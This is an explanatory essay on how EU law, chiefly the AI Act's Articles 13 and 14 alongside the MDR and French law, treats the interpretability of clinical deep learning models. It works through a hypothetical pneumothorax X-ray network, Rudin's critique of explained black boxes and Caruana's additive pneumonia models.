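# EU proposals for interpretable algorithms in healthcare and what they mean for deep learning

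## Clinical deep learning, the EU's rules and the meanings of "interpretable"

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic learns a task from labelled examples. Much of its medical use is in imaging, and Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau (2026), in *AI based medical devices*, single out the analysis of MRI scans, CT scans and mammograms. Such programs can be very accurate, but nobody can tell by looking at one why it gave a scan a particular score. Since at least 2016, EU institutions have proposed, and partly enacted, rules that people who use consequential algorithms, or are affected by the results, should be able to understand them. Much of that effort depends on the word "interpretable", which has several meanings, and whether a deep network can comply with a rule depends a good deal on which meaning applies.

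### From pixels to a score

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks from the lung into the space between the lung and the chest wall. *Pneumothorax Segmentation* (2019) reports that it occurs in 30–39% of patients with chest trauma, and one that enlarges can be fatal if not treated in time. Because of this urgency, Gooßen, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) compared three deep learning techniques for finding pneumothorax on 1,003 X-rays in *Deep Learning for Pneumothorax Detection and Localization in Chest Radiographs*. A hypothetical network that flags the condition takes one frontal chest X-ray and returns a score from 0 to 1. If the score passes 0.5, the hospital's software moves the image to the top of the radiologist's queue.

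*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 121-layer network of this kind, trained on a public collection of more than 100,000 frontal chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. The network's main target was pneumonia, which it detected better than the average of four practising radiologists on the F1 metric, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Newer systems are often larger but work on the same principle.

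The computer receives the X-ray as a grid of brightness values, 50,176 of them if the grid is 224 by 224. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position the computer multiplies every weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a three-by-three filter has −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over an evenly grey patch the sum is zero. Over a patch with brightness 0.2 in its left and middle columns and 0.8 in its right column, the sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. So this filter gives large values along vertical edges with dark on the left and bright on the right, as there might be at the rim of a collapsed lung.

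A layer applies many filters at once and typically replaces negative sums with zero. That last step matters more than it seems to, because without some such bend in the arithmetic all the layers would collapse into one big weighted sum. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on up the stack, until a single value can depend on a large part of the chest. At the end one last weighted sum, z, passes through the formula

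s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88.

No engineer picks the weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. For each labelled X-ray the computer works out a penalty,

L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

where y is 1 if the label says pneumothorax and 0 if it does not. For an X-ray with a real pneumothorax, a score of 0.88 costs 0.13 and a score of 0.10 costs 2.3. The computer then calculates, for every weight, how the penalty would change if that weight rose slightly, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the images, the penalties are small and the weights stay put.

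Printing out all of those millions of weights would not help the radiologist understand the score of 0.88. The weights are the same for every patient, and the score depends on how this patient's pixels interacted with them through all the layers. A single weight deep in the network has no medical meaning, because it multiplies one intermediate value that is itself a mixture of thousands of others. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that deep models have no unique solution. The same network trained twice from different random starts may end up with two quite different sets of weights that give nearly the same scores, so there is little reason to expect a "pneumothorax weight" in either. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, likewise notes that the billions of parameters in a large language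 model specify it completely without helping anyone understand it.

Good test scores are not enough, because a network can be right on its test images for a bad reason. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The X-ray network could go wrong in a similar way. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A network that had learned to detect drains, a kind of feature researchers call a shortcut, could score well on a hospital's archive and miss the patients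 who have not yet been treated.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers praised models as interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, and Schnurr finds that "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" are used with varying meanings and sometimes interchangeably. Four meanings are worth distinguishing for the pneumothorax network.

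The most modest meaning of "interpretable" is that the user knows what the score means and how far to trust it. A radiologist who sees 0.88 may take it for an 88% chance of pneumothorax. That is correct only if the manufacturer has checked that about 88 in 100 X-rays with scores near 0.88 really show one. Even then, the figure may not hold for a different group of patients. Suppose the network flags 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. In a trauma unit where 30% of patients have a pneumothorax, about 79 of every 100 flags are correct. On a general ward where 2% have one, only about 16 are. The network is the same in both places, but the radiologist should trust a flag much less on the ward. To interpret the output in this sense, she needs documentation of what the network is for, which patients the manufacturer tested it on, how often it errs and where it fails,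 but she doesn't need to know about its filters.

A much stronger meaning is that a person can follow the whole model. Lipton calls a model simulatable if someone could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation. He also describes a weaker property, decomposability, under which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these as rungs of a ladder, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. The pneumothorax network has neither property. A model that had both would look more like this:

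z = −4 + 0.3 × (gap between lung and chest wall, in mm) + 2 × (1 if no lung markings show beyond the lung's edge, otherwise 0)

With a gap of 10 mm and no markings, z is 1 and the score is 0.73. With a gap of 2 mm and visible markings, the score is about 0.03. The weights are made up, but a model like this is interpretable by design because a radiologist could check the sum on paper and object to any term in it.

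Someone still has to measure the gap, and if a deep network does that, much of the opacity moves to that network. Lipton adds that a model's form guarantees little about how interpretable it is. A linear model with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and a weight can change sign when the modeller adds or drops another feature. In his example, flu risk and vaccination can be positively or negatively associated, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

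People who ask for interpretability often want reasons for one particular output. A separate method can produce these afterwards without changing the deep network, and the result is called a post hoc explanation. For the X-ray that scored 0.88, this could be a saliency map, which colours the regions said to have driven the score, or a statement of what would have had to look different for the score to fall below 0.5. A third kind shows similar past cases. In *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images*, Sze-To and Tizhoosh (2020) used existing deep networks to turn 551,383 chest X-rays into lists of features, retrieved the past images closest to a new one, and let those images vote on the diagnosis. The radiologist sees the retrieved images alongside the probability and can judge whether they resemble her patient's. Lipton observes that post hoc explanations can be useful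 without revealing how the model works, just as people explain their decisions without describing their neurons. It is still unclear whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computed.

Lastly, engineers may be able to trace the internal computation. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* separates this kind of research, on how the parts of a model work together, from research on post hoc explanations. With the X-ray network, engineers might run thousands of images through it, record the values inside each layer, and find one group of values that rises whenever a chest drain is in the picture. They could then set that group to zero and run the patient's X-ray again. If the score drops from 0.88 to 0.35, they have good evidence that the score depended on the drain. This finding would be very useful to the manufacturer, who can retrain the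 network, and perhaps to an inspector, but of little use to a radiologist with a queue of images to read.

A device can have any of these without the others. The network may come with excellent documentation but no explanations, and a three-term formula may be easy to read while its scores are very inaccurate. Much of the argument over what EU law requires comes from people switching between the weaker meaning, understanding an output, and the stronger one, understanding a model.

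### The laws, and a device's path to the hospital

Three bodies of EU law are relevant to the network. The oldest, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and governs any use of personal data, including health data. It also restricts decisions that machines make about people without human involvement. When the GDPR was new and people were discussing a "right to explanation", Lipton asked what form such an explanation should take and how anyone could show that it was correct and not merely reassuring.

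The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) and its counterpart for laboratory tests on samples such as blood (IVDR, 2017/746) set the safety and evidence requirements for medical products, including software. A neural network that analyses X-rays falls under the MDR.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It covers AI in every sector and is strictest for the systems it classes as high-risk. One reason for the new rules, according to the European Commission's page *AI Act*, is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction. The Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, delayed their start for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

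Before selling the network, the company that built it, which the MDR calls the manufacturer and the AI Act the provider, writes down the device's intended purpose, such as flagging suspected pneumothorax on adults' frontal chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The purpose largely determines the risk class. ANM, the Romanian regulator, describes a scale from class I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to class III. Manufacturers can assess most class I devices themselves, but from class IIa upwards they need a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the device and its evidence before sale. Most medical device software is class IIa or higher, according to *MDCG 2019-11*, the consultancy OpenRegulatory's summary of the official guidance on software. The pneumothorax network is too, and its exact class depends on how much harm a wrong output could do.

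When the assessment is complete, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product. According to *Medical devices*, by the Austrian regulator BASG, the mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the device meets the requirements, although for higher classes a notified body backs it. It is not a government approval, though it is easily mistaken for one. The hospital can then buy and use the network, which makes the hospital a deployer under the AI Act. Shaverdov and colleagues expect hospitals to have mainly a deployer's duties, which include instructing staff in human oversight of the system. Schnurr adds that deployers are usually the first to notice failures, so hospitals must keep passing information to the provider long after the sale.

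The same classification determines whether the AI Act's strict rules apply to a device. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI system must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must also require third-party assessment. The pneumothorax network is itself a medical device and needs a notified body, so it counts as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reaches the same conclusion for the vast majority of AI medical devices. This could still change, since the Commission proposed in December 2025 that the Act should apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

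### Three views of what the law should require

Nobody in the debate defends giving hospitals a network that outputs a score with no other information, but there are three main positions on what more the law should require. The first is that clinical models should be interpretable by design. Its supporters argue that when a patient's life may depend on the output, a person should be able to follow the model itself, and that an opaque deep network is the wrong tool if an interpretable model will do. Others would keep the deep network for its accuracy and have the provider supply post hoc explanations of its outputs. Supporters of the third position put proof of performance first. They want trials, accurately reported error rates and monitoring in use, and they doubt that explanations add much safety.

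The disagreement is partly about facts. Schnurr holds that intrinsically interpretable models are regularly less accurate than the best black boxes, and that the gap is wider for complex data such as video and text than for tables. He also reports that some proponents of interpretable models deny that this trade-off is inevitable. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, though CERRE is responsible for its own conclusions. If an interpretable model could match the network on X-rays, the case for tolerating an opaque one would be much weaker. The second position depends on whether explanations are faithful to the network, and on whether they help radiologists catch more of its errors or just make them trust it more (automation bias). The third depends on test results holding up in hospitals unlike those that supplied the data.

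Patients complicate all three, because a formula that satisfies a radiologist may mean nothing to the patient whose lung it describes. She may care less about pixels than about whether a doctor also looked at the image.

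## What EU law and its drafts ask for

Between 2017 and 2024, EU institutions stated the demand for understandable algorithms five times, and what had to be understandable changed. In 2017, people had to be able to comprehend the system's computations. Under current law, a hospital has to be able to interpret the system's output. This change matters for deep learning because nobody can follow the computations of the pneumothorax network, but a radiologist may well be able to interpret its score.

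### From computations to outputs

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution mainly about who should pay when a robot causes harm, but its twelfth paragraph contains two demands about AI in general. People should always be able to get the rationale behind any decision made with the help of AI that can have a substantive impact on someone's life. It must also always be possible to "reduce the AI system's computations to a form comprehensible by humans".

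A manufacturer could meet the demand for a rationale with as little as "The score was above 0.5, so the software moved your X-ray up the queue." The sentence about computations is much harder to satisfy, because no known method condenses the network's arithmetic into something a person could follow without losing part of what the network computed. Strictly applied, the sentence would allow a three-term formula that a radiologist can check on paper, but not the deep network. On a looser reading, a saliency map would be enough, since anyone can look at a coloured X-ray, but the map should then match the network's computation.

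The sentence bound nobody. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, and the resolution was a request that the Commission do so.

The Commission first turned to outside advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. "Explicability" is one of its four principles. Under the guidelines, developers should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and its decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. The experts conceded that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes, they proposed keeping traceable records, giving auditors access, and communicating clearly about the system's abilities. How much explicability a system needs would depend on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong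 output could be.

Under these guidelines, the manufacturer could have kept its deep network if it offered the substitutes, which would have had to meet a high standard because a missed pneumothorax can kill. But the guidelines were voluntary, and Schnurr notes that they still are, because the AI Act refers to them only as a complement that companies may choose to follow.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, was the first of the five texts meant to become binding law. EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of legislation, shows its wording beside the changes that Parliament later voted for. Under the proposed Article 13, a high-risk system had to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output" and use it appropriately. This requirement no longer mentioned the computations, and "sufficiently" replaced "always". It also left out the people affected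 by a decision, because "users" meant those who operate the system professionally, such as a hospital.

A manufacturer could plausibly meet the proposal's Article 13 with a deep network and a good manual. Article 14, on human oversight, was more demanding in one respect, because it required that the people overseeing a system be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of it. Neither radiologists nor its own engineers could understand the pneumothorax network that well, because nobody can list every kind of X-ray on which it will fail.

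### Parliament's stronger version

Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its vote summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amended Article 13 was the strongest wording on interpretability to come close to becoming EU law. It would have required that providers and users be able to "reasonably understand the system's functioning", whereas the Commission had asked only that users be able to interpret the output. By the time a system went on sale, its provider would have had to use "all technical means available", in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make its output interpretable. Users were to know in general terms how the system works and what data it processes, well enough to explain its decisions to the person affected.

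The amendment's wording on technical means would have mattered most for the pneumothorax network. Saliency maps and retrieval of similar past X-rays were both available in 2023. A provider whose network gave only a score would have had to argue that these methods were not yet state of the art or did not make the output interpretable. A notified body could have asked why the company used a deep network at all, since choosing a simpler model is also a technical means. The amendment had no exception for lost accuracy, but it tied the required transparency to the system's intended purpose, so a company could have replied that a less accurate detector would defeat that purpose. Of the binding texts and drafts, this amendment would have made an opaque model hardest to defend.

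Parliament's amendments made the test for human overseers easier by replacing "fully understand" with "sufficiently understand". But they also added an item to the instructions for use, on the degree to which the system can explain its decisions. A new Article 4a set out general principles for all AI, including "appropriate traceability and explainability". Operators only had to make their best efforts to follow these principles, which added nothing to the ordinary requirements for high-risk systems.

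Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the resulting Act became law in 2024. The negotiators dropped "all technical means available" and the duty to make the system's functioning understandable, and returned to the Commission's wording about interpreting the output. They also dropped the article of general principles, but its sentence on traceability and explainability survives almost unchanged in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They removed the user's duty to explain decisions to affected people as well, leaving only a separate right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers few patients.

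The new item on explanation remained in a weaker form. A less demanding requirement for overseers also remained, and they must now "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The word "relevant" makes this achievable, because a radiologist can learn that the network misses small collapses at the top of the lung without knowing everything else it might miss.

### Articles 13 and 14 as amended in 2026

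The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone and simplify it. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 13, Article 14 or Annex IV. Articles 13 and 14 therefore keep their 2024 wording, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

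The central duty is in Article 13(1) of the AI Act, which requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it properly. It also requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so that providers and deployers can meet their other duties under the Act. A hospital, for instance, must use the network according to its instructions and have people oversee it, so it needs the information those tasks require. Article 13(1) does not specify a numerical threshold, method or test for transparency.

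Article 13(2) then requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and Article 13(3) lists what they must contain. The qualifiers in that list are easy to skip, but much of the legal argument depends on them. Point (b), on the system's characteristics and limits, has seven items:

| Item in Article 13(3)(b) | Qualifier | What it could mean for the pneumothorax network |
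|---|---|---|
| (i) Intended purpose | none | Flagging suspected pneumothorax on adults' frontal chest X-rays |
| (ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and whatever may affect them | none | The share of cases it misses, and lower accuracy on images from portable machines |
| (iii) Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks | none | A missed case may wait longer if staff leave unflagged images until last |
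| (iv) Technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining the output | "where applicable" | A description of the saliency map, if the product has one |
| (v) Performance for specific groups | "when appropriate" | Separate error rates for patients with a chest drain |
| (vi) Specifications for input data, or other relevant information on training and test data | "when appropriate" | The image resolution it needs, and which hospitals supplied the X-rays |
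| (vii) Information that enables deployers to interpret the output | "where applicable" | Whether 0.88 means an 88% chance, and for which patients |

Under the final text, the provider of a high-risk system must always state its accuracy, but must describe its ability to explain outputs only "where applicable". This suggests that some lawful high-risk systems have no such ability. The 2021 proposal had no item on explanation. Parliament's version included one without its own qualifier, but put "where appropriate" over the whole list. The final text is therefore firmer than Parliament's on accuracy and risks, but more qualified on explanation.

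The phrase "where applicable" is odder in item (vii). If Article 13(1) requires every high-risk system to let deployers interpret its output, it is hard to see when information for doing so would not be applicable. Perhaps the drafters had in mind outputs that need no interpretation, such as a machine stopping.

Under point (d) of the same list, the instructions must describe the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, including "the technical measures put ...". Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee while they are in use. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system when that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a radiologist reads every X-ray whatever its score.

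Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to monitor the system for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it. Point (c), the most relevant here, requires that they be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account factors such as "the interpretation tools and methods available".

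Point (c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only if they are available. People who want more explanation from AI often cite it, and it does show that the legislators knew of such tools. The strongest word in the clause may be "correctly". A saliency map that coloured the edge of the lung when the score came from a chest drain would lead the radiologist to interpret the output incorrectly, so adding it would leave a provider further from compliance than adding no map.

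### What Annex IV and the recitals add

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, a file for regulators and notified bodies that the hospital normally never sees. It covers the system's design in considerably more depth than the instructions for use. The provider must set out the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also record any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, and assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs.

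Most of this is feasible for a deep network. The company can explain how many layers the network has, what it was trained to optimize, and that engineers set the threshold at 0.5 because a lower one produced too many false alarms. It cannot explain the relevance of each weight, if "parameters" means weights. But the word probably refers to the choices and inputs that shape the system, since otherwise almost no neural network could have a complete file, and the same annex clearly applies to trained models. The entry on trade-offs may be the most useful. A company that rejected an interpretable model because it missed more cases should say so there, with figures, which a notified body can then question.

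Since 2024 the Act has allowed small and medium-sized companies to provide these elements on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-cap enterprises, which are somewhat larger. Companies must still demonstrate compliance, but a start-up's account of its design will probably be shorter.

Two recitals bear on interpretability. Recital 27 repeats the expert group's 2019 principles and describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability", the phrase from Parliament's discarded article, but it calls these principles non-binding. Recital 72 gives more support to a strict reading of the law. It gives concern about the opacity and complexity of certain systems as the reason for Article 13, and says deployers should be able "to understand how the AI system works" and to judge how well it functions and what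 its strengths and weaknesses are. This is close to the duty about functioning that the negotiators removed from Article 13. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that no article contains.

### Two readings of the same articles

On the narrow reading, a provider satisfies Articles 13 and 14 by telling the hospital clearly what the output means, how often it is wrong and when not to rely on it. On the broad reading, the system must also give reasons for each output, so the radiologist can see why this X-ray scored 0.88.

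Schnurr's 2025 paper for the think tank CERRE defends the narrow reading. His term interpretability "in the narrow sense" means understanding why a system produced a certain output, which is what the broad reading requires. Schnurr holds that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can in general make its outputs interpretable enough for the Act. For example, knowing that a network confuses skin folds with the edge of a collapsed lung helps a radiologist guess why it flagged a particular image. In his view, interpretable models or post hoc explanations are necessary only where a specific risk cannot be dealt with otherwise, and he would leave it to guidelines or standards for each field to identify those cases.

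The text and its drafting history support him. Article 13 is about the output, and people often interpret outputs without knowing how they were produced. A doctor who reads a potassium level of 6.5 needs to know the normal range and the error of the test, but not how the laboratory's electrode works. Article 13 relies mainly on a set of instructions, and most of the required contents concern purpose, performance and risk. Schnurr adds that the Act gives deployers only a selection of the technical documentation, partly to keep the information digestible, and that aggregated information can protect trade secrets. The legislators also had a draft that required all available technical means, and they chose a different text.

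The broad reading would also be hard to apply in practice. No agreed method exists for measuring whether a person understands an output well enough, and understanding varies from person to person, so an inspector would have no threshold for deciding that a provider had explained enough. Schnurr points out that a system could instead report how uncertain its output is for each case. The network might show 0.88 for one patient, and for another add a warning that the image is unlike those it was trained on. This helps the radiologist decide how far to trust a single output without giving any reason for it, and it fits Article 14(4) rather well.

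Schnurr also relies on Panigutti and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that the Act does not mandate explanation methods and depends instead on documentation and human oversight. They analysed the Commission's 2021 draft, which lacked the final Act's items on explaining and interpreting outputs. Their conclusion may well hold for the final text, but it needs a new argument. The new items could support either side, because they show that explanation now matters legally but include the qualifier "where applicable".

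The structure of Article 13 is a good argument for the broad reading. Its first paragraph covers how providers *design and develop* the system, and the second and third cover the instructions. If good instructions were enough, the first paragraph would add little. Lawyers normally assume that each provision of a law has its own effect, so Article 13(1) should require something of the product itself.

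Article 14 supplies a second argument. The overseer must be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", but she cannot tell from an average error rate which outputs to reverse. On a general ward, where only about 16 in 100 flags are correct, she can learn from the instructions that most flags are false alarms, but not whether a particular flag is one. To overrule a specific output for good reason, she needs some information about that output. Recital 72 refers to understanding how the system works, which suggests that the legislators expected the information to come from that understanding.

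This second argument seems to me better in general but weaker for the X-ray network, because the radiologist can look for the edge of the lung herself and so has a reason to accept or reject the flag. Consider instead a hypothetical program that uses fifty routine measurements to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the next twelve hours. The doctor cannot check the prediction by looking at the patient, because the sepsis has not developed yet. If she has only a score and an error rate, she can follow the program or ignore it, but she can hardly oversee it. Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with the risks and the context of use, so it could require reasons for the sepsis program's predictions but not for the X-ray network's flags.

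The narrow reading fits the Act better as a minimum for all high-risk systems. "Sufficiently", "appropriate" and "where applicable" are strange words for a legislature that meant to require reasons for every output. But the narrow reading does not give providers a safe harbour, and a company whose users cannot independently check an output should not count on its manual being enough. The narrow reading is also cheaper for the technology companies among CERRE's members, which is a reason to check Schnurr's argument, but the argument mostly holds up.

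Neither reading makes opaque models illegal. The AI Act's list of prohibited practices does not include opacity, and no article requires a provider to choose a model that is interpretable by design. Even on the broad reading, a deep network with sound post hoc explanations would comply. Other provisions suggest that such systems can be approved. Article 15 requires protection against "adversarial examples", inputs crafted to make a model err, to which neural networks are known to be vulnerable. The 2026 amendment added a list of the types of AI that notified bodies can seek authorisation to assess, which includes generative AI and machine learning systems that process images and video.

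The Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 do not settle the choice between the readings of Article 13, because they cover duties under Article 50. According to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026), those duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 and help people recognise when they are interacting with an AI system. *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (InfoEUROPA, 2026) lists what appear to be the same guidelines in the EU's Official Journal of 12 November 2026. Guidance on Article 13 falls under Article 96, which requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on applying the Act alongside product laws such as the MDR. The Commission can also limit Article 13 for devices if the MDR protects patients equally well, but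 this power is part of the wider dispute over device law.

Notified bodies will probably be the first to choose an interpretation. Under the amended Article 43, they check the Act's requirements as part of the assessment they already carry out for medical devices, and they will have to accept or reject actual manuals. If they disagree, the same network could pass in one member state and meet objections in another until a standard or a court ruling resolves the disagreement.

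### France's explicability duty

Before the AI Act was adopted, France's bioethics law of 2 August 2021 added an article (L. 4001-3) to the public health code on medical devices whose algorithms have learned from massive data. The designers of such an algorithm must ensure that its functioning is explainable to users (*l'explicabilité de son fonctionnement*). The pneumothorax network, trained on a large archive of X-rays, is this sort of device. The article also covers what health professionals must be able to see and what they must tell patients.

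The French duty, like Parliament's 2023 amendment and unlike Article 13, is about how a system functions. It has no "sufficiently" or "where applicable", which on paper makes it the stricter rule. But the law does not define explicability, and the users are health professionals, not engineers, so the dispute between the narrow and broad readings remains. A designer could say that a clear account of what the network responds to, how training shaped it and where it fails explains its functioning to a radiologist. A patient's lawyer could answer that an account which fits every X-ray equally well does not explain how the network functioned on the patient's X-ray.

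A manufacturer might also question whether France may enforce a stricter rule. The MDR generally forbids member states to restrict the sale of compliant devices, and the AI Act sets harmonised rules for the whole Union. Article 2(11) of the Act expressly lets member states keep laws that give workers more protection when their employers use AI. The Act has no similar provision for patients. France could reply that its article regulates medical practice, which EU law largely leaves to national governments. That defence works well for rules on what a doctor must tell a patient, but less well for a duty on the product's designers.

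## The view that clinical models should be interpretable by design

Under the AI Act, a provider may choose an opaque network for a high-risk task even when an interpretable model would work as well. Before the Commission drafted the Act, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against allowing this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she suggested a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. People who want clinical models to be interpretable by design still tend to start from her paper.

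### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a trade secret, and she considers deep networks usually too complicated. She objects most to the common practice of keeping the black box and explaining it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation cannot be exact, because a simple model that matched the black box on every patient would make the black box unnecessary. If the two models agree on 90% of patients, a doctor who relies on the simpler one gets a wrong account of one patient in ten and cannot tell which patients those are.

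Even when the two models give the same output, they may compute it differently. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model explained the scores by a factor that COMPAS did not use. In a hospital, an explanation could similarly attribute a patient's score to her age when the network had based it on her blood tests.

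It is also hard for doctors to combine a black box's output with what they already know. If a sepsis program flags a patient who had surgery that morning, the doctor may want to discount the flag, because surgery can raise the white cell count without infection. That makes sense only if the program has not already accounted for the surgery, which she could check if its formula were readable. Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

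Rudin disputes the usual defense of black boxes, that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, above all for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure). Part of her evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the models, finding false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting them.

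Rudin also argues that models that are both accurate and readable should often exist, because a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many different models may come within, say, one percentage point of the best, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to read. This is a good reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The argument is weaker for chest X-rays, because a short formula over raw pixels would be far too inaccurate to belong to the set.

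### Additive models and the asthma rule

The three-term formula for pneumothorax gave the gap between lung and chest wall a single weight, so every extra millimetre added the same amount to z. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each x is one of the patient's measurements, and each f is a curve fitted to data from past patients. The total passes through the same formula that turned the X-ray network's last sum into a score. A doctor can find out why a patient got her score by reading one value off each curve.

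Suppose a model of death from pneumonia has a baseline of −2.1. An 86-year-old woman gets +0.35 for her age, +0.5 for high urea in her blood and −0.2 for having asthma. Her z is −1.45, which makes her risk of death 19%. Only the age value comes from a real model; the other numbers are made up. The doctor can see that asthma *lowered* the estimate and can ask why. Modellers can also add a few terms that depend on two measurements at once, such as age and cancer, and draw each as a heat map.

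The real model is the work of Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, who returned to a project from the mid-1990s. Its researchers had wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a plain weighted sum. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

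Another program in the project, which learned readable rules, exposed the asthma pattern that Lipton retells. Patients with asthma looked safer only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also got more aggressive care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead because they could find the weight on asthma and change it.

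Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 terms, including ten pairs of measurements that the computer selected from 1,035 possible pairs. The false asthma rule appeared again, as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Deleting it would raise the 86-year-old woman's estimated risk from 19% to 22%. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever recorded them had entered normal rates as 0.

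The additive models were about as accurate as the black boxes of the time, both on pneumonia and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
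| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

The asthma case is the best argument for this view, because test scores could not have exposed the model's rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the rule made the model's predictions more accurate, and deleting it would probably lower the AUC slightly. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have revealed the problem, but only by sending asthmatic patients home.

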